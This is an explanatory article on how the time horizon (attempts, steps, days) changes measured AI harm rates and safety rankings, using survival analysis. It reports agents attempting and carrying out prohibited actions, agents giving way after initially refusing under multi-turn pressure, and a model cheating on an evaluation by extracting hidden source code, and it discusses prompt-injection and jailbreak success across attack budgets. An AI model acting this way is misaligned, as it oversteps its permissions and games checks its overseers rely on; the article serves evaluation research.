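# Choosing the time horizon over which an AI system's harms are measured

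## What does it mean to measure an AI system's harms over a time horizon?

Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes test AI systems for harmful behaviour. They send a chatbot hostile prompts, or let an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools, often many times in a row) work on a task, and count how often something goes wrong. Each count covers a limited amount of use, such as ten attempts by an attacker, fifty steps by an agent or a week of conversations. The horizon is the amount of use over which the evaluator counts harms. Changing it changes the reported risk, even if the system behaves exactly as before.

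Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers has a 1% chance each day of deleting data it had no permission to delete, regardless of what happened on previous days. The chance that it does this at least once is 6.8% over a week, 26% over 30 days, 60% over 90 days, and 97% over a year. These figures are equally correct, and which one a manager needs depends on how long they plan to run the agent.

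Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease, because a risk figure is incomplete without the period it covers. *Cancer outcomes research*, a review of ways to measure the burden of cancer, notes that textbooks often define risk as the probability of an event in a specified period, but that it is more correctly "the probability as a function of time".

### The parts of a risk statement

Stating the period is not enough either, because "26% in 30 days" doesn't specify what happened, to what, or when counting began. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for clinicians, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) advise researchers to define the event, the time scale, the point of entry and the risk set (everyone who could experience the event at a given moment) before any analysis. Similarly, a complete statement about an AI system specifies the harm, the unit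 (a run, a user or a whole deployment), time zero (when counting starts), the scale of exposure and the horizon on that scale. For the server agent, it might read, "In one deployment, the probability of at least one unauthorised deletion within 30 days of continuous running, counted from the day the agent first gets write access, is 26%."

Measured harm depends on whether one counts every attempt by an agent to do something out of bounds or only the attempts that take effect. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), which audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and 22 incident reports, keeps the two separate. In one experiment that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the choice of figure changes the measured risk by a factor of two over the same time horizon. The attempt rate is closer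 to a measure of the agent's own behaviour, while the completion rate also depends on how well the surrounding software blocks it. Bouke adds that the two can never be fully separated, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what the environment has let it do so far.

The unit matters because risk accumulates across users as well as over time. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of harm by the horizon, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is harmed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Bouke gives the general formula for N agents as 1 − (1 − F)^N, where F is the probability for one agent, and warns that independence is a substantive assumption. It may not hold, because copies of one model share flaws. If outcomes are dependent, the probability can be anywhere from F to the smaller of N × F and 1, which is 1% to 100% in this example.

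Time zero is the moment from which exposure counts for each unit, such as the first message of a conversation, the day a user signs up, or the hour an agent gets its credentials. At short horizons, the choice of time zero can greatly change the measured rate of harm. *Factors Influencing Background Incidence Rate Calculation*, a comparison across an international network of health databases, measured how often medical conditions appeared after two different starting points, a visit to the doctor and 1 January. Over a two-day window, starting from the visit raised the measured incidence by up to 100 times, and by about 27 times in the pooled estimate. Over 28 days, the ratio fell to 1.4. Presumably people go to the doctor when something is already wrong, and they may well open a chatbot for the same reason. If so, counting harms from the first message rather than from midnight will make a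 large difference over an hour but very little over a month.

Time zero also has to match the group under study. Alligon and colleagues describe a study that found Oscar-winning actors lived almost four years longer than less successful ones. The study had counted the years before the win as years lived with the prize, although winners had to survive those years in order to win. A reanalysis that corrected this found no significant difference. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. A company might grant wider permissions only to agents with three months free of recorded harm, then count that group's exposure from launch. No harm could appear in the group's first three months, because any agent with recorded harm in that period would have been excluded.

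### Scales of exposure

Exposure is the amount of use during which the harm could have happened and someone would have recorded it. There are many ways to count it, and the choice matters because, unlike miles and kilometres, the different measures have no fixed conversion factor.

Counting attempts suits cases where an attacker keeps rephrasing a forbidden request or an agent retries a failed job. Steps, each usually one action by the agent and the response from its tools, suit long tasks, although how much fits into a step depends on the surrounding software. Tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, are easy to log, but a wordy model gets a lower rate per token simply by writing more. Conversations are a natural unit for chatbots but vary enormously in length. A user-week is one person having access for one week, however much they use the system. Published evaluations differ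 in the units they use. Bouke found 17 different attempt units in the audit, from a tool call to a minute on the clock, and points out that the numbers for risk per tool call, per turn and per minute are not comparable. Working out which unit an evaluation used is also hard. When a second reader coded 30 of the evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers, the two agreed on the attempt unit half the time.

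Measuring harm per hour instead of per task makes the result depend on speed, which can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents process invoices, and the harm is a payment to the wrong account. The fast agent takes ten minutes per invoice and gets 1% of them wrong, while the slow one takes an hour and gets 3% wrong. The fast agent makes fewer errors per invoice but, on average, twice as many per hour of work.

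| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per invoice | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Chance of harm per invoice | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of at least one harm in an hour of running | 5.9% | 3% |
| Chance of at least one harm in 100 invoices | 63% | 95% |

The fast agent looks about twice as dangerous as the slow one if we measure harm per hour, but three times safer if we measure it per invoice. A firm with 100 invoices to pay should use the per-invoice figure, because the amount of work is fixed and the fast agent will finish it sooner. The hourly figure matters if the queue never empties, or if a human supervisor has to catch the errors and can only watch for one shift.

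An hourly rate of harm also depends on things unrelated to the model's behaviour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. It doesn't give exact running times because these vary greatly with the agent's setup and with the company whose computers serve the model. If the same model runs on hardware that is twice as fast, its harms per hour roughly double while its harms per task stay the same.

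Calendar time is the scale that boards and regulators usually think in, and it is the furthest from actual use. An agent that works two hours a day has run for only 60 hours after 30 days. If the harm can only happen while the agent is running, the server agent's 1% "a day" does not carry over to an agent that runs continuously. Calendar time also mixes people who have just started with people who started long ago. *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications* describes hospital data that gave contradictory results when researchers analysed them by calendar date and by time since admission. The apparent harm on the calendar scale was an artifact of which patients were being compared on each date. The mix of new and existing users also shifts when an AI product gains users every week, so a rise in harms in its tenth week may reflect a large number of first-day users.

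### Hazard, survival curve and cumulative incidence

Three quantities from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen, make all this exact. Let T be the step (or day, or attempt) at which the harm first occurs. The hazard at step t is

h(t) = Pr(T = t, given T ≥ t),

the chance that harm occurs at step t, given that the run is still going and no harm has yet occurred. When exposure comes in separate steps like this, the hazard is an ordinary conditional probability between zero and one, as *Survival prediction models* explains, and not a rate per unit of time. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, apply the definition to agents that choose at every step between claiming a reward and deferring it. Their hazard at step t is the chance that an agent claims at that step, having deferred at all the earlier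 ones.

The survival curve is the probability that no harm has occurred by a given length of exposure. To get through K steps unharmed, a run has to get through each of them, so the chances multiply:

S(K) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(K)).

The cumulative incidence, F(K), is the probability that harm has occurred by horizon K. If nothing else can end the run first,

F(K) = 1 − S(K).

With a hazard of 1% on each of 30 days, S(30) is 0.99^30, or 0.74, and F(30) is 26%, the figure given at the start. Adding up the daily risks gives 30% instead. The sum is close to the true figure while the total is small, but by day 100 it reaches 100%, while the true figure is 63%.

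Hazard can fall while cumulative incidence rises, and people often confuse the two. Suppose the hazard is 10% at the first step, 5% at the second and 1% at the third. Cumulative incidence then rises from 10% to 14.5% to 15.4%, even though the hazard has fallen tenfold. Cumulative incidence can never fall as the horizon grows, so finding more harm in a longer test is not by itself evidence that the hazard rises with use.

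A single point on the curve is also not enough to recover the hazard. An agent with a 26% cumulative incidence at 30 days may carry a risk of 1% every day, or a risk of 26% on the first day and none afterwards. This is why Bouke objects to reading a rate measured at one budget (the limit on attempts, steps, tokens or time that an evaluation allows) as a risk per attempt.

A run is censored when observation ends before anyone knows whether or when harm would have occurred, as when an agent reaches its step limit without causing harm. The Kaplan-Meier estimator is the standard way to draw a survival curve from data that include such runs. A competing event, such as task completion or shutdown, ends a run so that the harm can no longer occur in it. When competing events are possible, the simple formula for F(K) gives too high a figure if it uses the harm hazard alone.

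### METR's "time horizon" measures something else

METR's charts of AI progress use "time horizon" in a different sense, to mean the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

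In a January note on the limits of the time horizon measure, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. METR rejects the reading that it is how long AIs can work independently, so a five-hour time horizon does not mean that the model can be left alone for five hours. The measure is of capability. A longer time horizon means that an agent can do harder tasks, but the harm per day of use could be higher or lower.

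The two kinds of horizon are easy to confuse, partly because the mathematics looks the same. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. But the hazard here is of failing at the task, which is often harmless, and Ord states that the minutes measure how long a human would take, not how long the agent runs. Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

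A more basic problem with reading METR's curve as a survival curve for a run is that the curve compares short tasks with other, longer tasks and never follows one task from start to finish. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of this type cannot rule out a failure hazard that rises as a task goes on, however precisely it is measured.

Harmful conduct affects METR's time-horizon figure only through the way runs are scored. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same agent software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement and says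 that its testing focused on capabilities rather than alignment. A harm count over the same runs would treat the first act of cheating in each run as the event and record how many steps into the run it happened.

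## How much do harm rates and safety rankings change with the horizon?

Testing the same system for longer should reveal at least as much harm, but the increase depends on the system and the kind of harm. Two systems' harm rates can therefore differ widely at one horizon but be similar, or even ranked in the opposite order, at another. Attack tests give the clearest measurements because attackers can retry after failing and testers can record how many tries they needed. Researchers have also studied longer horizons by extending conversations with agents and repeating whole runs.

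### Attack success by number of attempts

Prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often such attacks succeed within 1 attempt and within 15, on a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan and several partners. In each of the benchmark's 28 scenarios, a successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The last column below shows what the 15-attempt success rate would be if attempts were independent, 1 − (1 − p)^15, where p is the rate for a single attempt.

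| | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

An attacker is about 15 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5 with one attempt, but 10 times as likely with 15 attempts. The one-attempt ratio is uncertain because Opus 5's rounded rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but the ratio falls with more attempts for any value in that range. The ratio between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rises from 2.5 to 2.75, which rounding alone could explain.

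With more attempts, the ratio between Sol's and Opus 5's risk shrinks, but the gap between them grows from 2.9 to 18 percentage points. Whether the difference narrows or widens therefore depends on which measure is used. Part of the fall in the ratio is arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the higher rate approaches that limit first. If attempts were independent, the ratio would have fallen to about 13. It fell further because Sol's measured risk is further below the prediction for independent attempts than Opus 5's is.

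The figures also show that comparing systems at different horizons is misleading. Sol's rate for one attempt (3.1%) is not far from Opus 5's rate for 15 attempts (2.0%). If each developer had published only one of these numbers, the models would have looked roughly similar, although their rates differ at least tenfold at equal horizons. The models may not have been tested under the same conditions, because Anthropic tested its own without additional safeguards and other companies' through their public services, which may include some.

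The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at up to 100 attempts for an earlier Anthropic model, on Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply 38% success with ten attempts, close to the observed rate, and 99% with 100. The observed rate with 100 attempts was much lower, probably because some targets are much harder to break than others. Even so, a reader who saw only the 4.7% would have had little idea of the risk from a persistent attacker.

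Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible score for several releases, and the results no longer distinguished between them. It says the replacement gives more signal with few attempts. The two benchmarks use different scenarios and attacks, so the drop from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't measure how much the models improved.

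### Longer conversations

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 180 scenarios twice, first with a limit of 4 turns and then with a limit of 10. In each scenario, an agent does routine work with simulated tools while another AI model, playing the user, presses it to overstep. In one, the user presses the agent to close a building permit while a fire inspection is still outstanding. Across five models, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% (78 of 180) with the 4-turn limit to 49.4% (89 of 180) with the 10-turn limit (p = 0.035).

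That is a modest rise for two and a half times as many turns, although some runs ended before they reached the limit. The rise also varied by type of harm, so a single factor for adjusting to longer conversations would be wrong for most of these harms. In the 35 scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, the unsafe share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. In the 35 about objective drift, where pressure gradually replaces the agent's original goal, it stayed at 62.9%. In the remaining 110, it rose from 30.9% to 35.5%.

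The 10-turn runs were new runs, not continuations of the 4-turn runs. Given the totals, the p-value implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went from unsafe to safe. Extra turns cannot undo a harm, so those 6 must come from chance variation between runs or in the judging, and some of the 17 probably do too. A study could isolate the effect of length by letting each run continue to turn 10 and recording the turn at which it first became unsafe.

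Jia and colleagues analysed 170 unsafe runs and found that the agent's first unsafe act came within two turns in 93 of them (55%). It came that early in nine of the ten analysed failures of GPT-4o-mini, but in none of the ten analysed failures of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A two-turn test would have caught all but one of GPT-4o-mini's failures in this sample and none of Gemini's, which would make Gemini look much safer than it is. Ten failures per model is a small sample, though, and the models mostly failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini usually acted without authority, while Gemini tended to lose track of the goal or ignore consequences.

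*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of conversation length. The study tested 13 models on simulated workplace tasks in which an adversary tries, usually over many turns, to get a prohibited action carried out. Full conversations averaged 14.7 turns. The table shows the percentage of adversarial runs that ended in the prohibited action, for six of the models and on average.

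| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |
| Average of all 13 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 17.0 | 22.2 |

The average rate nearly quadruples between one turn and full length, but the order of the 13 models never reverses. A short test does miss some differences between models. Sol and Opus 4.6 tie at 0% after one turn but end at 2% and 4%. Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.3 70B tie at 1% after one turn but end at 8%, 5% and 7%.

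The growth from 4 turns to 8 is 44%, whereas Jia and colleagues found only 14% between 4 and 10. The design of the tests probably accounts for much of this difference. Of the 22 types of attack in BLINDSPOT, 14 unfold in stages and only three are one-shot, so in many runs the adversary starts with innocent requests, which give the agent little chance to do harm. The curve therefore depends on the adversary's script as well as on the agent, and it would be different in a real deployment where the dangerous request comes first.

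Asif and colleagues also traced 16 unsafe runs turn by turn. None failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. These runs can't be typical of the benchmark, because its average rate at four turns is already more than half its full-length rate.

Many runs begin with the agent refusing, and a test that stops there would count them all as safe. The share of these runs in which the agent later took the prohibited action ranged from 5% for Sol to 60% for Mistral Large 3. For GPT-4o it was 27%, or 15% of all its adversarial runs. Since GPT-4o failed in 22% of runs overall, about two thirds of its failures came after an initial refusal. About a fifth of Mistral Large 3's failures did, because it seldom refused at first.

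These shares assume that the figures for refusals and for overall failures describe the same runs, which can't be true for some models. Sol, for example, fails after a refusal in 4% of runs but fails overall in only 2%. The figures for Luna, Terra and Opus 4.6 have the same inconsistency. I trust the broad pattern, that many refusals by weaker models don't last, more than any one model's share.

Repeating the whole conversation also lengthens the exposure. Asif and colleagues measured the share of scenario and attack combinations that produced at least one failure within a given number of runs. The share rose from 3% in one run to 11% in ten for Sol, and from 59% to 87% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's risk was about 20 times Sol's after one run and about 8 times after ten, but the models' ranking again did not change.

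### Reversals in published results

Rankings do sometimes reverse. In another set of tests for the Opus 5 system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is in effect the average risk at a horizon of one attempt, and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which is the risk at a horizon of 200. In several pairs of results, including the three in the table below, the attacker's success rate per attempt was lower against the system it broke in more scenarios. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it acts, and "probes" are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions.

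| Test | System | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 with thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 without thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Coding, with probes | Opus 5 with thinking | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | Sonnet 5 with thinking | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 without probes | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
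| Coding | Mythos 5 with probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

In the computer-use test, each version of Opus 4.8 faced 2,800 attack attempts. With thinking, about 200 succeeded, all in seven scenarios, an average of 29 per broken scenario. Without thinking, about 174 succeeded across nine scenarios, an average of 19. An attacker who gets one try at a random scenario therefore does slightly better against the version with thinking, but one who gets 200 tries breaks more scenarios against the version without it. If the pattern is real, thinking must make some scenarios easier to break and others harder, because a change that made every scenario easier to break would raise both the number of successes and the number of broken scenarios.

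But 14 scenarios are weak evidence. The case for a real difference is strongest if all seven scenarios broken with thinking were also broken without it. The comparison then depends on the two scenarios broken only without thinking, and if thinking made no difference, two scenarios with differing results would still differ in the same direction half the time. The difference per attempt is also weak. Even if all the attempts were independent, which they are not, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The coding reversals depend on one scenario out of 40 for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and on three for Mythos 5. The results do show that the two measures can lead to different conclusions in a real evaluation, including about whether a safeguard helped.

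The evidence is better for reversals between attacks on the same model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a "fragile" intuition that an attack with a higher success rate on one attempt stays ahead however many attempts are allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack trailed another on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth.

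Feng and colleagues' explanation is that attacks differ in how much their chance of success varies across the harmful requests in the test. Suppose one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every request at each attempt. After one attempt per request, the success rates are 30% and 10%. After 15, they are 30% and 79%. Feng and colleagues fit a smoother model, in which the share of requests that have resisted all N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α is small when many requests have a chance of success close to zero. Given enough attempts, the attack with the larger α has the higher success rate, whatever the rates were on a single attempt.

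Evaluators can also reverse the ranking of attacks by giving them different budgets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares two attacks, here called X and Y, on an open model. Under the original protocols, X got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while Y got five parallel series of up to five tries each and succeeded on 64%. When X got five responses and Y got one series of up to five tries, X succeeded on 66% and Y on 16%.

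Each of Y's tries builds on the previous ones, so cutting four series removed four starting points as well as reducing the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises comparing attacks at stated budgets and, where possible, reporting results at several budgets. That seems right to me, and it applies equally to comparisons between models.

The largest study of rank changes measures reliability at ordinary tasks, not harm. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks, which ranged from jobs that take a person under five minutes to jobs that take over two hours. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. The top four models on the shortest tasks were within two points of each other, well inside the margins of error, so GLM-4.5 Air's first place is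 weak evidence that it was the best of them. Its fall behind the other three is more convincing, because they all stayed at about 80% or above on the longest tasks.

Another pair of models in the study shows that a short test can miss a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored nearly the same on the shortest tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest tasks they scored 54.5% and 34.3%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

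As with METR's curve, however, the long tasks in Khanal and colleagues' study are different tasks from the short ones, not longer runs of them. Llama's success rate rose from 37.4% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes to 54.5% on the longest tasks. If success meant getting through a single run without failing, the rate could not rise as the run went on. The study is good evidence that results on short tasks predict results on long ones poorly, but only indirect evidence about the effect of the horizon within a run.

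### When rankings can reverse

A reversal needs nothing more exotic than one agent whose risk comes early and another whose risk is steady. Suppose agent A has a 1% hazard every day, like the server agent described earlier. Agent B has a 5% hazard on its first day, perhaps because it can misread an unfamiliar system, and 0.2% on each day after that. Their cumulative incidences are

F_A(K) = 1 − 0.99^K

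F_B(K) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.998^(K−1).

| Horizon | Agent A | Agent B | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0% | 5.0% | B |
| 6 days | 5.85% | 5.95% | B |
| 7 days | 6.79% | 6.13% | A |
| 30 days | 26% | 10% | A |
| 90 days | 60% | 21% | A |
| 365 days | 97% | 54% | A |

B looks worse through day 6 and better from day 7. Its hazard falls below A's on day 2, but by then it is four percentage points behind and makes up only about 0.8 points a day. A one-day test would show B to be five times as dangerous as A, while a month-long test would show A to be two and a half times as dangerous as B. Both results would be correct, but neither should decide the choice of agent for a deployment of a different length.

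The choice also depends on whether the agent runs continuously or is repeatedly restarted on new systems. If B's risk comes from being new to a system, then each of 30 one-day deployments on unfamiliar systems carries its first-day hazard. If outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, compared with 10% for one continuous 30-day deployment. For A it is 26% either way. If B has already completed its first day on a system safely, it is the better choice for any remaining length of time there.

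The ranking of two agents cannot reverse if the evaluator counts one type of harm, no competing event can end a run, and one agent's hazard is at or below the other's at every step. An agent's survival curve at a given horizon is the product of its chances of getting through each step so far without causing harm. If B's chance is at least as high as A's at every step, B's curve is at least as high at every horizon.

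Even when the horizon doesn't change which of two systems is riskier, it can greatly change the ratio of their risks. Suppose two agents have constant daily hazards of 2% and 1%. The first is twice as likely to cause harm within a day, 1.75 times as likely within 30 days (45% against 26%), and only slightly more likely within a year (99.9% against 97%). The ratio approaches one because nearly every deployment of either agent eventually causes harm, although the first agent's daily hazard is still double the second's. A ratio reported without its horizon is therefore hard to interpret.

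Each of the conditions matters. With two types of harm, one agent may leak more data and the other delete more, so their ranking depends on how the evaluator weighs the harms as well as on the horizon. Competing events can reverse a ranking even if the harm hazards never cross, since an agent that finishes or crashes early has less time to do harm. If the hazards do cross, the ranking may reverse, but not necessarily within the period that matters. An agent with a daily hazard of 5% on day one and 1% afterwards has a higher cumulative risk until day 42 than one with 1% on day one and 1.1% afterwards, so the crossing doesn't change their ranking for a 30-day deployment.

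## Does the risk of harm rise, fall or stay level as use continues?

How well a short test predicts the harm in a long deployment depends on whether the risk of harm changes with use. An evaluator who assumes the early risk will continue overestimates later harm if the risk falls and underestimates it if the risk rises.

The Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, covers both cases with one formula:

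S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here t is the exposure, s sets the scale and k sets the shape. Harm has occurred in 63% of runs by the time t reaches s, whatever the value of k. When exposure is continuous, the hazard is a rate, and for this curve it is proportional to t^(k−1). It falls with exposure if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the exposure reduces the hazard by 24% if k is 0.6 and increases it by 41% if k is 1.5.

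The table compares three agents that all have a 26% cumulative incidence at 30 days, like the server agent described earlier.

| Horizon | k = 0.6 (falling hazard) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 1.5 (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 12% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 30 days | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 90 days | 44% | 60% | 79% |
| 365 days | 74% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A one-day test would make the first agent look about 20 times as dangerous as the third, although the third is the most dangerous over 90 days.

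Each shape has a plausible cause in AI agents. The hazard may fall because an agent is most likely to misread its permissions or the layout of a system when it first meets them. It may stay constant if every step carries the same small chance of a mistake, as when an agent pays one similar invoice after another. It may rise in long runs because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so the software running the agent may cut or summarise the oldest messages, including the one that told the agent not to touch a certain database. One run can combine all three causes, and a Weibull curve would then fit badly, because a Weibull hazard can't fall and later rise.

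### The dispute over failure at tasks

Most of the debate about how AI agents' hazard rates change over time concerns failure at tasks rather than harm. But the statistical problem is the same, and the debate shows how easy it is to misread the data.

Ord argued for a constant hazard because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Humans fitted this pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested, as one explanation, that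 people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but k showed no clear relation to model size. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI agents keep failing at a higher background rate.

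These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since adding a second parameter always improves the fit. Claude Opus 4.5's results remained puzzling, because it did very well at the 50% level but only averagely at the 80% level. A lower k, closer to that of humans, would explain this, but its estimated k was similar to other models'.

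The value of k matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 4.3 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about 16 seconds. The data aren't enough to determine which curve to use for such extrapolations. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that each fitted seven models better than the other did, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% task length is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take over 10,000 easy tasks.

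### How differences between scenarios imitate a falling hazard

In a footnote to his original paper, Ord gave the main objection to reading a k below 1 as a falling hazard. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to decline, even if it is constant within every task.

The same thing happens with harm. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing harm at each attempt in half of its scenarios, and no chance in the other half. The cumulative incidence after n attempts and the average hazard at attempt n are

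F(n) = ½ × (1 − 0.9^n)

h(n) = 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) / (1 + 0.9^(n−1)).

| Attempt | Vulnerable share of scenarios still without harm | Average hazard | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.8% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 50% |

The hazard in each scenario stays constant, but the average hazard among the scenarios still being counted falls almost to zero. Vulnerable scenarios leave the count once harm occurs, so a growing share of those that remain are ones in which harm was never possible. Statisticians use the term frailty for these unmeasured differences in vulnerability. One example is the uneven difficulty of the targets in the attack tests described earlier.

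The low hazard at attempt 50 applies only if the agent stays in the same scenario. A scenario that has gone 50 attempts without harm is almost certainly one of the safe ones, but the agent itself has not become safer. If it moves to a new scenario chosen at random, its hazard returns to 5%, however long it has already run elsewhere. A company therefore could not get its agents past the dangerous early phase by giving them a trial period in test scenarios.

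The average hazard can even fall while the hazard rises in every vulnerable scenario. If the hazard in the vulnerable half is 40%, 50% and 60% at the first three attempts, the average over all scenarios where no harm has yet occurred is 20%, 19% and 14%.

Zhao's proof makes Ord's footnote exact. A Weibull curve fitted to success rates across tasks of different lengths could come from tasks whose individual k is equal to the fitted k or any higher value, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks. A fitted k of 0.6 therefore rules out a within-task k below 0.6, but it is compatible with a hazard that falls more gently, stays constant or rises. Zhao also simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed in difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for the best models. So Ord was persuaded by a k below 1 for every model, but one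 would expect the same result if every hazard were constant.

### What repeated runs can recover

Running each task more than once can show how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs at tasks of a given length. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, two runs of a random task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has an even chance on every task, both runs will succeed 25% of the time.

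Zhao uses this to estimate the within-task k. In the model, a task's cumulative hazard is its own difficulty multiplied by (t/s)^k. Running a task twice doubles the cumulative hazard, as would making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task therefore both succeed as often as one run would if the task took two hours. The equivalent length is 1.4 hours if k is 2, and 3.2 hours if k is 0.6. An analyst can therefore find k by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two.

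Zhao applied the method to METR's data and found no statistically clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For many of the most capable models, the hazard appeared to rise. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for k lay entirely above 1 for all five of these models in METR's older data and for nine of ten in the newer data. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that independently estimated values of k above 1 from METR's data.

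These results are fragile. When Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed human experts instead of estimating their times, the count fell to three of five in the older data and none of ten in the newer. Runs launched together may also share technical faults, which would make them agree more often and push the estimate of k up. Comparing only runs started at different times still gave an estimate above 1 for all five older models, but for only three of the five newer models that had enough such runs.

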